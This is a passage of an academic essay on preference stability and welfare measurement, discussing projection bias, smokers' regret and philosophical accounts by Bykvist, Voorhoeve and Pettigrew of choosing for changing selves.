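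Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by asking the same question each time. In a study described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 818 physicians with an average age of 69 considered the same scenario in 1999 and again three years later. They imagined that brain damage had left them permanently unable to speak understandably or recognise people, though not terminally ill. The researchers grouped them by how much life-sustaining care they wanted. Because the scenario stayed the same, a doctor who moved between groups was not simply imagining a different illness. But he might have been close to the boundary both times and changed his preference only slightly.

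When a patient's circumstances change, a new answer may not mean a new preference. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, interviewed 104 people whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. They held the interviews after appointments at which the patients had discussed their latest scans, and repeated them over the following months. A patient who stops wanting aggressive treatment after a bad scan may have wanted it all along only for as long as it might work, so his underlying preference may be settled even though his answer has changed.

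The same explanation may account for part of a pattern in *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of studies of older people with several illnesses. Most were willing to accept treatments such as resuscitation, ventilation or continued dialysis in their present state of health, but fewer wanted them when researchers described a terminal illness or a state of dependency. These patients may have had a steady preference for treatment in some conditions and not in others, or they may have misjudged how they would feel in the worse condition and would ask for treatment once they were in it. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people as their health worsened.

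Asking people for their reasons helps somewhat in telling whether a preference is lasting. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a research review, reports that most studies covered specific treatments, and that most participants were white people living at home in North America or Europe. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, looked at older adults' reasoning as well as their priorities. If a woman swaps her first and second priorities but explains both in the same words as last time, her preferences have probably not changed much. If her reasons are new, the change is harder to dismiss as a slip.

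### Choosing a snack for next week

Someone with no record of past answers can still try to predict what she will want. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how well people do this with an everyday choice. They offered a free snack to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital, and promised to deliver it in a week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

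Half the participants chose a snack just after lunch, and half chose one late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Within each half, the experimenters promised some people delivery after lunch and others delivery in the late afternoon, which made four groups of fifty. The table gives the share of each group that asked for an unhealthy snack.

| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery after lunch |
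|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since those expecting a late-afternoon snack asked for more chocolate and crisps. But their hunger when choosing also mattered. Everyone in the right-hand column would eat the snack on a full stomach, yet those who were hungry when they chose were much more likely to order something unhealthy.

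A week later, the experimenters let everyone choose again. Of the roughly one hundred people who had asked for fruit, about seventy now took an unhealthy snack. Only about five of the other hundred switched to fruit. Random errors cannot explain this imbalance, because if everyone had fixed preferences and made errors at the same rate both times, about as many people would have switched in each direction. Errors might account for at most ten or so of the seventy-five switches.

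Misjudged hunger cannot explain all of the switching either, since many people switched when they were about as hungry as before. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias, and compare the participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Their result also shows why a recurring preference may not be the only settled one. If the experimenters had returned every week for a year, they might have found that people reliably wanted fruit for next week and chocolate for now.

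Many participants in the experiment felt that they ought to take the snack they had first picked, and the experimenters had to assure them that they could have anything. This should worry anyone who relies on repeated questions. A person who gives the same answer twice may have a settled preference, or she may just remember her first answer and want to seem consistent.

### Projection bias

Other people make the same mistake about much larger changes than missing lunch. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They express this as

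ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

Here *c* is what the person will consume, *s* is the state she will be in when she consumes it, and *s′* is her state now. Her true enjoyment is *u*, and *ũ* is her prediction of it. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. When α is 0, she predicts correctly, and when it is 1, she assumes her tastes won't change at all.

Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 after lunch, while an apple is worth 5 at either time. Her α is 0.5. If she is hungry when she chooses a snack for after lunch, she predicts the chocolate will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and orders it, but it is worth only 2 to her when it arrives. If she had chosen after lunch, she would have predicted 2 and ordered the apple.

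The Amsterdam figures give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. When people's hunger was the same at the time of choosing and the time of eating, the hungry group asked for unhealthy snacks 78 per cent of the time and the group that had just eaten did so 26 per cent of the time, a gap of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for after lunch shifted 36 points towards the lower figure, and people who had just eaten shifted 30 points towards the higher one when choosing for a hungry afternoon. Treating these shares as valuations gives an α of about 0.3 for the hungry people and 0.4 for those who had just eaten, which suggests that people adjusted more than halfway to their later state.

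People make similar errors about illness. In research that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people who were not ill rated life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted how good their lives would be a year later. Those who got a kidney had overestimated their quality of life, and those who did not had underestimated it. The dialysis comparison could mislead if the two groups read the scale differently, but the transplant study compared people's predictions with their own later reports. In a further experiment, people's predictions moved closer to patients' reports when researchers prompted them to think about how patients adapt.

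The model assumes that people correctly foresee the state they will be in but misjudge what they will want in that state. A student might therefore know that cigarettes are addictive, start smoking in a stressful year with a plan to quit when she graduates, and then find that she wants them far more than she expected. Her mistake is about what the craving will be like, so more facts about addiction might not help her, but talking for an hour with someone who has tried to quit might.

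Loud noise is an exception to the claim that people get the direction right. They expect to get used to living with it, but they tend to find it more and more irritating.

### How much people expect to change in ten years

Hunger comes and goes within a day, but the boy with the tattoo needs to know how much he will change by forty, and people of all ages seem to predict this badly. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people between 18 and 68. Some predicted how much they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the reports of people ten years older, so both groups were describing the same decade of life.

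In the study most relevant to preferences, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 7,130 people to name their favourite music, holiday, food and hobby, and their best friend. Participants then said either whether each had been the same ten years earlier or whether it would be the same ten years later. People predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the past decade. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present in those over fifty. The researchers chose these questions because people are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was.

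Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between predictions and memories. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, complained that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. That is a little unfair, since the paper did include one check against such data. It compared the personality scores of 3,808 Americans who had completed a questionnaire twice, about ten years apart, using a measure of agreement that is higher when people change less. Agreement was 0.52 for these Americans, 0.51 between the study participants' present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between their present and predicted personality. Memories therefore appeared accurate, while predictions understated change.

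Noise weakens this check. The Americans answered on two occasions years apart, so their scores would have differed somewhat even if nobody had changed. The participants who made predictions rated their present and future selves in one sitting, so a passing mood would affect both ratings. Part of the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 may therefore be measurement error. The results of a recent paper, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, held whether or not the researchers corrected for unreliable measurement, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all its data came from Western democracies, and it studied personality rather than preferences.

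The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised the subtler problem that a person's best guess about her future can show no change even if she fully expects to change. Suppose a woman rates herself 4 out of 7 for extraversion and thinks she is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5 in ten years. If she has to name one number, she will sensibly say 4. The researchers would record a predicted change of zero, although she expects to move by one point. The questions about favourites have the same weakness. Someone who thinks each of her five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing should answer "the same" every time, even though she expects two of them to change.

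Quoidbach and colleagues partly answer Ellenberg's objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, without asking in what way. Again, people expected less change than older people reported. A question this vague avoids the objection, but it reveals little about preferences in particular.

A study of life satisfaction produced different results. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, surveyed 2,390 American adults three times, about nine years apart, and compared their predictions with what they later reported. They concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. That majority combines the roughly 38 per cent who predicted accurately with the 26 per cent who expected too much change. The other 36 per cent expected too little, so underestimates were still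 more common than overestimates. Younger people tended to expect improvements that never came. In any case, a person's satisfaction with life can stay the same while everything they want from it changes.

In a final experiment, Quoidbach and colleagues tried to show that the illusion costs people money. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. These prices were hypothetical, and people might offer less for an old favourite because the band has changed, for example if the singer's voice has declined, rather than because their own tastes have.

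The evidence makes it likely that the boy is underestimating how much he will change. The official who wants to stop him probably also underestimates how much he himself will change by the age of seventy, and the evidence does not show that the boy is worse at predicting this than the official.

### Predicting what someone else wants

Relatives often have to say what a patient would want when she can no longer speak. They know her history, including which of her resolutions never last, but they have to imagine a state they are not in. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs that shows how hard this can be. People who had just received a mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, and people without one offered $1.85. The experimenters asked each side to guess the other side's price, and rewarded accurate guesses. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers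 guessed that sellers would ask $4.39. Each side's guess was just over halfway from its own price to the other side's.

A daughter knows her father far better than those people knew one another, so her error may not be as large as theirs. But if she is healthy and he is dying, she may well make the same kind of mistake. Her father made it too, if he wrote down his wishes while he was healthy. Efforts to deal with the problem by ensuring that doctors know and follow patients' wishes have been well-intentioned but have fallen short, according to *Dying in America* (2015), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body.

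Noise in a patient's answers also limits how accurately a relative can appear to predict them. Suppose the father has a fixed preference but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A daughter who knew his true preference perfectly would still match his answer only 90 per cent of the time. If she made errors at the same rate, they would agree 82 per cent of the time, which is as often as he would agree with himself if asked twice. A daughter who matches him 80 per cent of the time may therefore understand him about as well as anyone could. Studies of relatives' predictions should compare their accuracy with how often the patient's own second answer matches the first.

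Governments deal with whole populations rather than single patients, so for smoking they can simply ask people who started young.

### What a smoker's regret shows

*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong, Hammond and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known survey of this kind. In late 2002, the researchers interviewed over 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90 per cent regretted having started. Repeated waves of the project's American survey, up to 2010–11, found regret among 88 to 90 per cent of smokers.

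The percentage of smokers who express regret can stay steady even if individual smokers change their minds, since some may begin to regret smoking as others stop regretting it. But when the percentage is this high, only a small share can have changed their minds. If 90 per cent of a group express regret on each of two occasions, at least 80 per cent of the group must have expressed it both times.

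Other surveys give lower figures. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, found that 71.5 per cent of smokers in a nationally representative American survey from 2014 regretted starting. The difference may come from how the surveys chose people or worded their questions rather than from a fall in regret. Even at the lower figure, a large majority of smokers wished they had never started.

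The 90 per cent figure is not the chance that a girl who starts smoking at seventeen will regret it, because these surveys cover only people who still smoke. They leave out people who smoked for three years at university and then stopped without much trouble, who may not mind having done it. They also leave out smokers who have died, some of whom would presumably have had the most to regret.

Saying that one regrets smoking also takes no effort. In *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*, based on a 2020 survey, 66.4 per cent of smokers intended to quit, but only 35.4 per cent intended to do so within six months. Some of those who put it off may be afraid of failing again, while others may say they regret smoking because they know other people disapprove. *Rationalization and Regret among Smokers in Thailand and Malaysia* considers the second possibility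 by examining whether social norms explain differences between the two countries. The repeated attempts to quit that Goodin relies on are more convincing evidence, because they take effort.

Even sincere regret can have two explanations. The smoker may have a settled preference, either one she had all along and failed to act on or one she formed later and has kept. Or she may regret smoking only because she is now suffering the consequences of a benefit she has already had. Similarly, when the credit card bill arrives in March, a man who spent a week in Venice may wish he had stayed at home. If he had paid in advance, he might have come home with no regrets. His regret depends on when someone asks him, because in March he has to pay the bill and can no longer enjoy the holiday.

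The forty-year-old smoker is in a similar position. At seventeen, smoking helped her fit in with friends whose opinion meant a great deal to her. She may not have seen them for twenty years, but she still has a cough from smoking. If researchers ask her only at forty whether smoking was worth it, she will give little weight to the evenings she spent with those friends, even if they were the best of her life.

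Smokers' regret is stronger evidence than that of the man back from Venice, because the people in these surveys still smoke and some presumably still enjoy it. But by then much of the enjoyment may be relief from a craving that smoking created. A healthy smoker of twenty who still has the same friends and already wishes she had never started would provide better evidence, because she still benefits from smoking.

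## Measuring welfare when the preferences that measure it change

Even if researchers knew exactly what the smoker wanted at seventeen, at twenty and at forty, they would still have to decide which of those preferences to use to measure how well her life has gone. This is hardest when a choice changes the preferences of the person making it.

Bykvist describes a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will prefer whichever life he picks. Bykvist also describes a bachelor who will regret his choice whether or not he marries. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that his own falls short, and wish he were single. If he stays single, his standards will stay relaxed and he will wish he had married. Neither man can decide by asking which choice he will later approve of.

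### One choice, several verdicts

Ann is deciding whether to marry. The table shows how strongly she favours each life now, and how strongly she would favour each one later, depending on what she chooses. Zero means she is neither for nor against that life.

| | Marriage | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Ann now | 4 | 6 |
| Ann later, if she marries | 8 | 3 |
| Ann later, if she stays single | 2 | 6 |

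Ann now rates single life at 6 and marriage at 4, so by her present preferences she should stay single. If she married, she would rate marriage at 8 and single life at 3, so by those preferences she should marry. If she stayed single, she would rate single life at 6 and marriage at 2, so by those preferences she should stay single. Another rule judges each life by the preferences she would have while leading it. She would rate her marriage at 8 and her single life at 6, so under this rule she should marry.

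A compromise gives weight *w* to her present rating of each life and 1 − *w* to her later rating. Marriage then scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 4*w*. Single life scores 6 whatever the weight, since she rates it 6 both now and later. Marriage scores higher if *w* is below 0.5.

The last two rules compare ratings from different selves, so rescaling one self's ratings can change the result. If we multiply single Ann's later ratings by 1.5, she gives marriage 3 and single life 9. She still prefers single life and would make the same choices as before. But single life now beats marriage by 9 to 8 when Ann judges each life by the preferences she would have in it. Under the compromise, single life scores 9 − 3*w* and marriage scores 8 − 4*w*, so single life wins for every weight from 0 to 1. Unless something fixes the size of single Ann's units relative to married Ann's, the same preferences can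 yield either verdict.

### Judging each life from inside it

Bykvist favours the rule that tells Ann to marry, and he reaches it by showing that two attractive ideas contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it. The second, which he calls Dominance, is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

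Suppose Clara can live in a city or a village. In the city she would feel little about her life, rating it 0, and would rate village life −2. In the village she would be pleased with her life, rating it 6, but would rate city life 8. She would prefer the city in either case, so Dominance implies that the city is better for her. But it is hard to see how city life, which would not be good for her, could be better for her than village life, which would be.

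Bykvist gives up Dominance. Someone might resist this in Clara's case, since she would spend her years in the village wishing she were elsewhere, but Bykvist has another case that is harder for them to answer. A man would be indifferent between two lives whichever he led, but he would detest both (−20) if he led the first and love both (20) if he led the second. Anyone who looks only at his preferences between the lives has to call them equally good, although he would be miserable in one and happy in the other.

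Dominance can also go round in a circle. Suppose that a woman would rank three careers as follows:

- as a nurse: cook, nurse, teacher
- as a teacher: nurse, teacher, cook
- as a cook: teacher, cook, nurse

Whether she became a nurse or a teacher, she would prefer nursing to teaching, so nursing is better for her than teaching. By the same reasoning, teaching is better for her than cooking, and cooking is better for her than nursing. The ranking she would have in each job is consistent, but together the three rankings leave her with no best career.

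On Bykvist's own view, each possible self's ratings count only for the life that self would lead. Suppose the bachelor would rate marriage −2 and single life 0 if he married, but marriage 8 and single life 6 if he stayed single. His rating of marriage if married is −2 and his rating of single life if single is 6, so on this view he should stay single, even though he will then wish he had married. Bykvist deducts nothing further for that regret because the ratings are of whole lives, including any regret they contain.

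He also considers averaging every possible self's rating of each life. Across Ann's two later selves, marriage averages 5 and single life 4.5. Marriage still ranks higher, but single Ann's low opinion of it now counts against a marriage she will never be in. For the man who would detest one life and love the other, both lives average zero, which is as bad a result as before.

Ann also can't use whatever preferences she ends up with. Marriage would then be better for her if she marries and worse if she doesn't, so she would have to know what she was going to choose before she could work out what to choose.

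Bykvist's rule still requires comparing the strength of attitudes across different selves. He points out that we often make such comparisons, as when we say that one friend loves her husband more than another loves his wife. He also suggests measuring how much a person favours something by how far she prefers it to something she is indifferent about. This sets a zero point, which is enough for the bachelor's case because changing the unit can't turn −2 into a positive number or 6 into a negative one. Ann would favour both lives while leading them, so her case also needs a common unit.

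The rule gives no weight to what Ann wants now. Bykvist can ignore present wants because he assumes, to keep the problem manageable, that a person has the same attitudes throughout any one life. He says that his solution doesn't deal with conflicts over time or with the creation of new preferences. But Ann already has preferences, and she may care about keeping them.

### Wanting to keep one's values

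In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve looks for a standard that a state could use to compare how well off people are. Arneson had proposed the satisfaction of the preferences that people would have about their own lives after calm and fully informed thought. Voorhoeve argues that changing preferences undermine this proposal.

In one example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to art school and stay poor, or go to business school, acquire a banker's tastes and get rich. Paul's limited preferences rank different circumstances while his outlook stays the same. His extended preferences also cover which outlook he has, and they include a preference for being a poor man who loves art over being a rich one who sees no value in it.

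Voorhoeve thinks a preference measure of welfare has to count extended preferences, which include preferences about what to value. His reason is that a person who didn't mind what she valued, and would happily swap her values for any that were easier to satisfy, could not be committed to anything. Part of being someone's friend, for example, is wanting to go on caring about her.

Voorhoeve scores Paul's possible lives by giving the best possible combination of circumstances and outlook a 1 and the worst a 0, then using gambles to place the others in between. Paul's best outcome is being a successful artist who loves art, and his worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. His life as a struggling artist who loves art scores 0.8, because he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. As an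 artist, he gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's tastes 0.3, though he would give it 1 if he were a banker.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Helping him stay an artist would then benefit him less than turning him into a banker, however much he wants to go on loving art. If we use his present preferences instead, we have to keep using them after he has changed. Changing him back into a poor artist would then count as a benefit, although as a banker he would regard it as a loss. Voorhoeve assumes nobody has coerced Paul or damaged his judgement, so we can't dismiss the banker's view as the product of mistreatment.

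Some apparent changes of preference don't raise this difficulty. If a woman cares only about pleasure, and her favourite dinner changes from fish to steak, we can judge both dinners by the pleasure they give her. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, in both cases because of the pleasure they give. But Pettigrew doubts that every change is like this. If a man would rather not have children, but would be very glad of a child once he had adopted one, it is hard to name one thing he wanted all along that explains both attitudes.

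The same problem affects Goodin's test, which uses a person's preferences about her own preferences to decide between a craving and a wish to quit. The test works if she continues to dislike the craving, but Pettigrew notes that people's preferences about their preferences often change along with the preferences themselves. As an artist, Paul is glad to love art, and as a banker he will be glad not to, so we would still have to decide when to ask him which outlook he would rather have.

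Voorhoeve suggests the state should measure welfare using a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise. The list would include health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours, along with whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that a single list, with the same weights for everyone, overrides people's own views of their good. Voorhoeve replies that the preference measure can't fully respect those views either when the views change.

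This weakens the complaint but does not fully answer it, since one measure may still respect people's views more than another. The list may be good enough for a government comparing its citizens, but it is not much help to Ann, because she could have health, friends and a successful career whether or not she married.

### Averaging over a person's selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers the problem as Ann faces it. He wrote the book after years of being unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a kind of committee of her past, present and future selves, and asks how the present self should choose on behalf of them all. The number he arrives at is meant to guide her choice, so it need not measure how well off she will be.

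His answer is to average the selves' ratings, giving each self a weight, and to allow for uncertainty in the usual way by multiplying by probabilities:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(s).

*a* is an option and *s* is a possible outcome. P(s) is the probability the person now assigns to *s* if she chooses *a*. Uₛ,ᵢ(s) is the rating her self at time *i* would give *s*, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight of that self. For each outcome, the weights add up to 1. The sum uses only her present beliefs because they should already include whatever her past selves had learned.

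The compromise rule for Ann is a simple case of this formula, with no uncertainty and no past selves. Now suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that marriage would change her as described and a 40 per cent chance that she would go on rating it 4. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.3, marriage scores 6.8 if she changes and 4 if she doesn't, so its expected score is 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.68. She should therefore stay single, although at the same weight she should marry if she were certain of changing.

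In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or join the police. She would rate the conservation job 5 both now and later. She rates the police job 3 now but would rate it 10 after absorbing her colleagues' values. She should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7. This threshold is higher than Ann's because Aneri would gain more from changing.

The result depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few constraints on them. It doesn't even require equal weights, since a person who had to give each of her selves an equal say might feel alienated from her own decisions. He instead offers considerations for setting the weights, which build on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Two selves may be connected because they share memories and beliefs, because they share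 values, or because one made sacrifices that benefit the other.

If the rule gives extra weight to selves who share one's present values, it favours staying as one is. Single Ann would agree with present Ann about which life is better, but married Ann would not. Present Ann may therefore give married Ann's view less weight when scoring marriage. If married Ann's view gets a weight of 0.4 and present Ann's gets 0.6, marriage scores 5.6 and loses to staying single. A greater change in Ann's values might lead her to love being married more, but it would also reduce the weight given to that love.

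Ann could reasonably complain that this doesn't settle whether she should marry. She should if she gives her present self a weight of 0.4 but not if she gives it 0.6, and Pettigrew would allow either weight. He does show her that the choice depends on how much she should care about a future self who doesn't share her view of marriage. A theory of rational choice may not be able to do more for her, but a third party who wanted to know what was good for Ann would need a more definite answer.

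### Putting two selves on one scale

These sums are meaningless without a common scale. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some readings are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Gambles between a person's best and worst outcomes can place her other outcomes on a scale of her own, but its zero and unit are arbitrary.

The simplest remedy is to score every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, as Voorhoeve does for Paul's lives. Pettigrew rejects this method because it makes a person's ratings depend on what he happens to imagine. If a man thinks up a torture worse than any he had imagined before, it becomes his new 0 and his rating of a lemon ice cream rises, although he values the ice cream no more than he did. This casts doubt on the claim that the banker's 1 is more than the artist's 0.8. Voorhoeve's main argument survives because it requires only that the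 two Pauls could disagree and that the banker could be better satisfied.

Another remedy is to look for things that both selves value equally. Ann may like chocolate ice cream as much after her wedding as before it, but she is rating whole lives, and her rating of a life with chocolate ice cream changes with her view of marriage. At most, the ice cream adds the same amount to her rating before and after the wedding, which fixes the unit of her scale but not its zero point.

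The zero point matters because Ann's two later selves belong to different lives. If we add 3 to all of single Ann's ratings, single life rises to 9 and overtakes marriage, which married Ann still rates at 8. In an ordinary vote among a fixed group of people, adding 3 to all of one voter's ratings would raise every option equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

Pettigrew proposes that a person compare how much her rating of something has changed over time with the gap between two ratings she gave at a single time. Suppose Ann, who is single, now gives 8 to single life in a house by the sea and 3 to single life with a two-hour commute. Once married, she might judge that her rating of marriage has risen by the gap that used to separate it from single life by the sea, so her new rating of marriage is 8 on her old scale. She might also judge that her rating of single life has fallen by as much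 as the commute would once have lowered it, so her new rating of single life is 3 on her old scale. Two such judgements fix the zero and the unit of her new scale relative to her old one.

People can plausibly do this, at least in retrospect, but Ann needs the numbers before she chooses. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can adequately imagine an experience that will transform her values, and the evidence on projection bias suggests that people who try will underestimate the change. Ann could ask women who have married how marriage affected their view of single life, but she would then be relying on their scales as well as her own.

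### The poet who no longer wants to write

Pettigrew's committee includes past selves, which many philosophers think should have no vote. Derek Parfit, in a passage that Pettigrew quotes, recalls that when he was young he wanted most to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not the desire would last. When he was older and had lost the desire, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Hare asked the same question about a classical scholar who wanted to drive trains as a small boy and is unexpectedly offered a job on the railway.

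The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide what to do partly based on what he wanted ten years ago. He took this as an argument against preference-based utilitarianism, which seems unable to explain why it is strange. Rønnow-Rasmussen's case of the sister who used to oppose the sale of the family house suggests the same conclusion.

To answer Brandt, Pettigrew needs only one case where giving a past preference some weight is permissible, and he begins with a case about two people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's education, and later gave up her own painting and walks to teach Roshni. The grandmother has died, and Roshni knows she hoped Roshni would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going. If she goes for her grandmother's sake, few people would say she has made a mistake.

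Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who spent years practising music in the hope of playing in a band and worked hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. She receives a university offer and an invitation to join a band on the same day. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends, and their work at school made it possible for her to study physics. He thinks she may give their wishes some weight, as Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's.

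The obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother never changed her mind and Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves didn't change their minds either, because they ceased to exist while still holding their values. This follows if a person is a series of separate selves. But most people would say that Blandine herself gave up music, and that she can release herself from her own plan, whereas Roshni can't release her grandmother from hers. If so, Blandine has no reason to honour her past wish beyond whatever she still feels for it.

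Even on Pettigrew's view, the poet's case is weaker than Blandine's. Parfit doesn't mention his younger self sacrificing anything for poetry, so if past desires gain their weight from sacrifice, the poet's may have none.

### Making people easy to please

Suppose Ann has a third option, a treatment that would leave her delighted to sit alone in a bare room watching television. She now rates that life 1, but after the treatment she would rate it 10. If all that matters is how well a life satisfies the preferences of the person leading it, she should have the treatment, because 10 is higher than both 8 and 6.

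If a woman wants to enter a trade that excludes women, a government could raise her measured welfare by opening the trade to her or by persuading her to want something else. If persuasion is cheaper, a government that counts only later satisfaction has a reason to choose it.

Bykvist's rule counts only what a person positively favours, which blocks one version of the trick. People can't improve their lives by acquiring aversions and then avoiding what they have learned to dislike. But the rule still counts Ann's attitude, because after the treatment she does favour her room. Bykvist can disqualify her attitude if it isn't rational, autonomous or authentic. That covers many cases of manipulation, but probably not a treatment that she understood and chose. He also allows for a version of his theory in which preferences decide only between equally worthwhile lives. That version rules out the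 bare room, but it relies on a separate judgement of what is worthwhile, which preferences were supposed to determine.

Voorhoeve has a more direct answer. The treatment is bad for Ann by her present extended preferences, and by his list it would still be bad for her after they had changed, because a life in the room contains no friends, no achievement and little use of her abilities. This means the state must tell a thoroughly contented woman that she is badly off. We would want it to be able to say so if she had been shut out of a trade and had stopped minding, but we would be less comfortable with it saying the same of a monk who owns almost nothing and has chosen to live alone.

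On Pettigrew's view, Ann's present values count against the treatment, and how much they count depends on *w*, the weight she gives her present self. The treated life scores 10 − 9*w*, marriage 8 − 4*w*, and single life 6. If *w* is the same for all three options, she should have the treatment if *w* is below 0.4, marry if it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and stay single if it is above 0.5. She can protect herself by giving little weight to a later self who shares so few of her values. But a treatment that pleased her later self enough could still outweigh almost any present objection, because the formula sets no upper limit on the later rating.

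### A day against decades

A lasting preference could matter more than a passing one in two ways. A person could have it on more days, so that satisfying it benefits her more often. Or its duration could give it extra weight, so that on any one day it counts for more than a briefer preference of the same strength, and perhaps counts even on days when she no longer has it.

The first idea explains a good deal without the second. Suppose the boy in the tattoo parlour would rate having the tattoo 8 today and −1 on each of the next 10,000 days, or about twenty-seven years. The total is −9,992, so he should not get it. If he wanted a transfer that would wash off tonight, the total would be 8 and he should have it. His wish is equally short-lived in both cases, and it counts in full on the day he has it. The permanent tattoo is a bad choice because he would still have it long after the wish had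 passed.

Bykvist sets duration aside in his main argument, but he remarks that a life can be good without being favoured at all times, if the favoured stretches make up for the others. This fits the idea of adding up days. Pettigrew's average can also fit it, depending on how finely he divides a person into selves. If each self lasts a year and all have equal weight, present Ann is one of thirty-one selves in a marriage of thirty years, and marriage scores (4 + 30 × 8)/31, or about 7.9. If there is only one present self and one later self, equal weights give marriage 6, which ties with single life. The marriage is the same in both calculations, so anyone who uses the average has to say how long a self lasts.

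Voorhoeve offers a reason not to give an outlook extra weight because it lasted longer. Suppose we judged Paul throughout his life by an average of his outlooks, weighted by how long he had each. If he spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, the artist's outlook would get three-quarters of the weight. Evening classes in art appreciation would then count as improving the banker's life, even if he saw no value in them. Adding up days avoids this result, because the classes satisfy nothing he wants on the evenings he attends them.

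Adding up a person's welfare day by day, using each day's preferences, has trouble with long-held preferences about a later time. Pettigrew adapts a case from Parfit and James Griffin in which Bill, an atheist all his adult life, has always wanted to face death without religious comfort. Minutes before he dies, he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his preferences at that moment count, he should send for one. Many people feel that he shouldn't, which suggests that his long-held conviction should still carry some weight in his last few minutes.

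Pettigrew explains the feeling differently. He thinks Bill probably still has his old values and fear is stopping him from acting on them. To test this, he describes Brenda, another lifelong atheist, who comes to believe in God after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day on a trip to the Vatican. She is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest. Her faith is only days old, but most people would be much more willing to grant her request than Bill's.

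Brenda's case suggests that decades of atheism count mainly as evidence. If the length of time were what mattered, her claim would be almost as weak as Bill's. Those decades make it more likely that Bill's sudden wish is panic, and they would make us doubt Brenda's wish too if we didn't know how she had spent the week.

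## Which choice economists count when a person's choices reverse

Economists usually judge what is better for a person by what she chooses, to avoid deciding which of her preferences should count. In standard welfare economics, if she takes an apple when she could have had cake, the apple counts as better for her. By the same standard, a policy makes her better off if it gives her something she would have chosen over what she had. This method requires no theory of the good life, and it works as long as her choices are consistent.

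When a person's choices reverse over time, we can't tell from them alone which option is better for her. If she orders an apple on Monday for delivery on Friday, then swaps it for cake on Friday, her choices seem to imply that each option is better for her than the other. She may have learned nothing new in between. The economist Robert Strotz modeled this kind of reversal formally in 1955, and later economists have mostly explained it by present bias.

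### Planning to stay sober

Nora is going to a party on Friday. Drinking there would be worth 6 to her that night, and the hangover would be worth −10 on Saturday. She counts the value of whatever happens today in full and multiplies the value of anything later by a fraction β, which for her is 0.5. On Monday, the party and the hangover are both in the future, so she halves both. Drinking is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and she plans to stay sober. On Friday night, only the hangover is in the future, so drinking is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, and she drinks.

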